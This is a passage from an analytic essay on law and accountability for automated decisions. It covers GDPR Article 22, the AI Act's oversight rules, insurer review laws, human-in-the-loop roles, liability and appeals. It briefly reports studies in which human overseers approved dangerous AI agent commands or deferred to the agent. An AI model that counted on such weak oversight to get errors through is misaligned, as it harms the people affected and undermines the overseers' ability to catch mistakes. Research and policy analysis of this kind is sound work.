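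People also escape responsibility for many of their errors. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared the hospital records of about 30,000 patients in New York with malpractice claims, and estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by clinicians' negligence filed a claim. Underwriters who judged mortgages by hand in the 1990s also made many poor predictions, which were noticed only when Freddie Mac's researchers compared them with a program's.

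Automation can make it easier to get a remedy if someone discovers the error. An officer who misjudges incomes makes different mistakes in different files, and each claimant has to contest a separate decision. Robodebt applied the same faulty method to hundreds of thousands of people, so lawyers could challenge it in a single class action, and the government could identify the affected debts from its own records and refund them.

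## What the law requires when no person decides

Lawmakers have two main ways to keep someone responsible for automated decisions. They can require a person to take part in each important decision, or they can let the machine decide and require someone to pay for harm, keep records or hear appeals. Most countries mix the two. EU law requires human involvement by default and allows machines to decide alone, with such safeguards, as an exception. Britain reversed that order for most decisions in February 2026.

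### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the law's explanatory text is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

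The word "solely" in Article 22 creates an incentive to add a cursory human check to automated decisions. Suppose two lenders each refuse 100 applicants. The first lender's program decides alone, five applicants ask for a review, and a person spends 20 minutes on each, or 100 minutes in all. The second lender has an officer confirm every refusal in ten seconds, which takes about 17 minutes. If the officer's clicks counted as human decisions, the second lender would save time and owe its applicants no review under Article 22.

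European regulators have long said that a company can't escape Article 22 through token human involvement, and courts have sometimes enforced this. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their role was more than symbolic.

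One firm may also run the program while another employs the person who makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered the case of a woman, OQ, who failed to get a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders made the decisions. The lender didn't have those details and couldn't have explained the score either, so OQ could have lost a loan because of a calculation that no company had to justify.

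The court rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to the National Law Review, it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 then fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

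The ruling doesn't specify how strong the influence must be. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on a German court's description of lenders refusing nearly everyone with a poor score. Like any rate of intervention, that refusal rate doesn't prove influence, because the lenders might have refused the same people without seeing the score. A regulator could check by having a lender's officers judge a random sample of files with the score hidden. If they approved half of the applicants they would normally refuse, the score would clearly have a strong influence.

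In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

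The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the plan as a move away from a general ban. The new wording would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention a formality. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle.

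An early compromise draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed their position on the wider reform in October 2026 and that the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February. The two still have to negotiate a common text, so the original Article 22 remains in force.

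Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, lets organisations automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

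The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Under the British regulator's guidance, reviewers should have the authority and competence to reject a program's recommendation, and should weigh it against the other evidence instead of applying it routinely. The officer who clicks every ten seconds would not meet this standard, but most other reviewers might. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had the authority, skill and time to disagree with their AI agent, yet they usually adopted its choices.

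### Oversight of systems and of insurers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, although knowing about the bias doesn't remove it.

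For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each decision, so a person on the loop could be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a watchlist, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Developers don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The original deadline for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but according to Cooley, an amending law came into force six days earlier. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. It says one reason for the delay was to give companies time to get the technical standards and guidelines they need.

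Some American states require a person to be involved when a health insurer denies a treatment as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified clinician to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Neither law stops a program from approving a claim on its own. The distinction is sensible because a wrong denial can harm a patient, whereas a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money.

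The mention of independent judgement matters because a doctor can sign a decision after almost no review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months that a system had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and didn't deny anyone care, since patients had already been treated.

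Neither California nor Arizona sets a minimum time for a review, so a regulator would probably need an insurer's logs to prove that its doctors weren't exercising judgement. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

### When there may be no decision at all

The European and American rules are written on the assumption that a decision exists, and they concern the part a person played in it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court had to consider whether there had been a decision at all. A tax officer entered details into a program, which produced a letter offering to accept about A$839,000 from a taxpayer named Pintarich as a payout figure that included interest. He paid, but the tax office later said he still owed interest.

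Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a conclusion reached by a person and some outward sign of it, and the officer had never concluded that Pintarich could be excused from paying the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, objected that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how agencies now work.

The majority's rule protects an agency from a badly drafted template, but it puts the risk on the citizen, who can't tell from an official letter whether anyone considered the case. It could also make automated refusals harder to challenge, since a court that reviews decisions might find that there is no decision to review. Australia's parliament has passed special rules to deal with this in some fields. Its social security law, for instance, treats the output of an authorised program as a decision by the head of the department.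 The citizen then has a decision to challenge and an office to hold responsible, even though the department's head never saw the case.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law will also have to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they leave to computer programs or make with substantial help from them.

### What the person is there to do

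Given how people paired with expert systems perform in experiments, a lawmaker who cared only about accuracy would often leave the person out. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine kinds of role a person might fill in an automated decision, and most have little to do with average accuracy. They define a human in the loop as someone involved in a single decision, which is the case-level role.

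In the most familiar role, correction, a bank officer might fix a program's plain errors, adjust for unusual circumstances or counteract its bias against a group. A person in a resilience role keeps the system working, or stops it safely, when the program fails. In a justificatory role, a person gives reasons that make the decision legitimate. A dignitary role protects the applicant from being treated as a set of numbers, and an accountability role gives people someone to blame or sue.

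The other roles get less attention. A person can slow a process down (friction), help users deal with the machine (interface), or serve as a symbol that human values still count (stand-in). Crootof and colleagues also describe a "warm body" role, which only preserves somebody's job.

These roles need different working conditions. An officer who corrects errors needs to know which past loans went unpaid. One who protects applicants' dignity needs time to listen to them. One who answers for the decision needs enough power over it to deserve the blame. Without that power, the officer becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they could not control. A bank that gives one officer all these tasks and two minutes per file has probably not provided the conditions for any of them.

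Crootof and colleagues criticise lawmakers for falling into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that programs handle unusual cases badly, assume that people handle them well, and add a person, hoping to get the best of both. But the combination creates its own problems, such as automation bias. Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves about how far to trust machines, so they take no general position on who should decide. They recommend that lawmakers state which role the person is meant to fill and then regulate the whole arrangement, including its design, staff and organisation, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

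They used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final version improved on it somewhat by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That covers overseers' working conditions better than a bare requirement for oversight, but it still doesn't specify their role.

### Oversight that people can't perform

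In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that the policies assume, without testing, that people can do this job, and that the evidence suggests they can't. He also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed program on the grounds that a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and then blame that person when the mistakes get through.

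His first point has held up well in many settings. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But the point is too broad as a claim about all human oversight. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, people clearly improved the results when they judged the sentences the AI was least confident about. An agency could copy that arrangement and measure whether it works.

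Green's second point depends on what agencies would do without the rule. If a legislature would have banned a program but accepts it because an official will check each case, the rule has helped a bad program get adopted. If the agency would have run the same program without any check, the rule may do little harm, apart from giving people false confidence. Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

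Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use in marketing and policy to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are. In robotics, where the phrase fits, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the motors, so a person can join an actual loop. A decision about a benefit or a loan usually has no such return path. Calling the official a human in the loop therefore leaves unclear what the official sees, when they can intervene, and whether intervening changes anything.

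That criticism is fair, but Wilson and colleagues overstate its legal consequences. Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, lets people see their personal data however a company made its decision. Wilson and colleagues write that this right applies only to solely automated decisions, so a nominal human role could leave people without protection. What people may lose is the specific right to information about the program's logic, along with the safeguards in Article 22, which is still a serious loss. They don't measure how common humanwashing is, but they propose surveys of how often staff override the systems they work with.

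Chiodo and colleagues propose a more exact test of whether a person's involvement is meaningful. They model the program as a machine that can consult a person, and count a consultation as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results. For example, a route planner that proposes a single route for the driver to accept or reject makes no real queries. A planner that ends by offering several routes makes one, and a planner that works out the trip with the driver step by step makes many.

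Under this definition, a person who can only halt the machine has no influence on its result, because Chiodo and colleagues don't count halting as a result. That works for a route planner, which the driver can ignore, but less well for a loan, since an officer who blocks the program's approval has in effect refused the applicant. The test can also be hard to apply. A company could ask its staff questions and ignore their answers, and an auditor may need to analyse the whole process to prove that the answers make no difference.

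Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which consulting a person more often makes a result easier to explain but responsibility harder to assign. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 addresses this. The trade-off may be less strict than they suggest, because people could use a log of every question and answer to see who contributed what, though they would still have to judge how much blame each contribution deserved.

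### Making a company answer for the machine

The second legal approach doesn't require treating a person as the decision-maker. Digital Diagnostics, the maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR, accepts liability for the system's errors when clinics use it as intended, and it carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has called on developers of autonomous medical AI to do both since 2019. This protects family doctors whose clinics use the system but who couldn't have checked its result. Such a promise wouldn't normally cover a disease the system isn't designed to detect, or a clinic that ignores a positive result.

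A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise, so some countries impose responsibility by law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a car onto the road as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but must take over if the car gives a proper warning. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer must compensate people the car injures, and can recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

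New EU rules on defective products explicitly cover software, including AI, and apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective.

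The rules cover death, injury, and damage to property and data, but not the loss of a loan or a welfare benefit. A refused applicant would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it.

Strict liability gives companies a reason to prevent errors only if victims discover the errors and file claims. In the New York malpractice study, fewer than 2% of harmed patients did. If patients harmed by a medical AI claimed at the same rate, and its average error caused $100,000 of harm, its maker would expect to pay less than $2,000 per error. A safety check that cost $5,000 for each error it prevented would save patients from far more harm than it cost, but the company would lose money on it.

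Insurance makes a victim who claims more likely to be paid, and an insurer can demand safety measures or charge more for a risky system. But an insurer needs a rough estimate of how often the system will fail. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A law that requires insurance could therefore keep a system off the market because nobody has enough data to price the risk, even if the system is safer than the people it would replace.

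### Which roles the substitutes can fill

Logs and audits can do some of a human checker's work better than the checker, most clearly in detecting bias. Suppose a lending program refuses 20% of applicants from one group and 25% of equally qualified applicants from another. An auditor would need about 1,100 applications from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, so an officer who looks at one file at a time could hardly notice it. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them will generally have to keep those logs for at least six months.

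An audit helps future applicants more than someone the program has already refused, who needs a way to appeal. An appeal can bring in facts that the program never had, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and somebody has to listen to the applicant and give reasons. Hearing appeals is also cheaper than having a person decide every case, because most people don't appeal.

This saving is also the main weakness of appeals. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims denied in 2023 by insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. The insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials. So out of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed fewer than ten and won at most about four. The number of wrong denials could be far higher. A person whom a medical system wrongly clears also has no reason to appeal.

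The table compares the nine roles with their best substitutes. The roles are those of Crootof and colleagues, but the assessments are not theirs.

| Role of the person | Best substitute | What the substitute leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Audits for errors and bias, appeals for unusual cases | Wrong decisions that nobody appeals |
| Resilience | Automatic limits and a safe shutdown | Failures that the designers didn't foresee |
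| Justification | Logs, published rules and a duty to explain | Somebody who personally stands behind the reasons |
| Dignity | A hearing with a person on request | A hearing before the decision takes effect |
| Accountability | A company that is liable and insured | Personal blame |
| Stand-in | None | The symbol itself |
| Friction | A compulsory delay or a cap on cases per hour | Second thoughts, unless somebody uses the delay to think |
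| Warm body | None | The job |
| Interface | A help desk | Little, if people can reach it |

It may be better to hold the company accountable than an officer who only confirmed the program's output, since the company can pay compensation and change the program and the officer can't. But the family of someone killed by a machine may want a named person to admit fault or go to prison, and a fine that shareholders pay won't give them that. A law could partly meet this demand by making a particular executive responsible for the system, provided that executive has the power to stop it.

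Dignity is harder to assess because people disagree about what it requires. If it requires a person to consider every applicant before refusing them, no appeal can replace that, and a patient who needs treatment this week may not be able to wait for one. If it requires only that people can get a hearing when they want one, a good appeal provides more than a routine check would. A Cigna doctor who rejected a patient's claim in 1.2 seconds hardly respected the patient as an individual, even though a human made the decision.

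A successful appeal also corrects only one case unless somebody looks for others like it. The Australian government kept using Robodebt's averaging for more than two years after a tribunal member had rejected it. A person who decided every case could in principle have applied the ruling to the next one. For appeals against an automated system to have a similar effect, the law would have to make the organisation search its logs for other decisions with the same fault and reopen them, even if the people affected had not complained.
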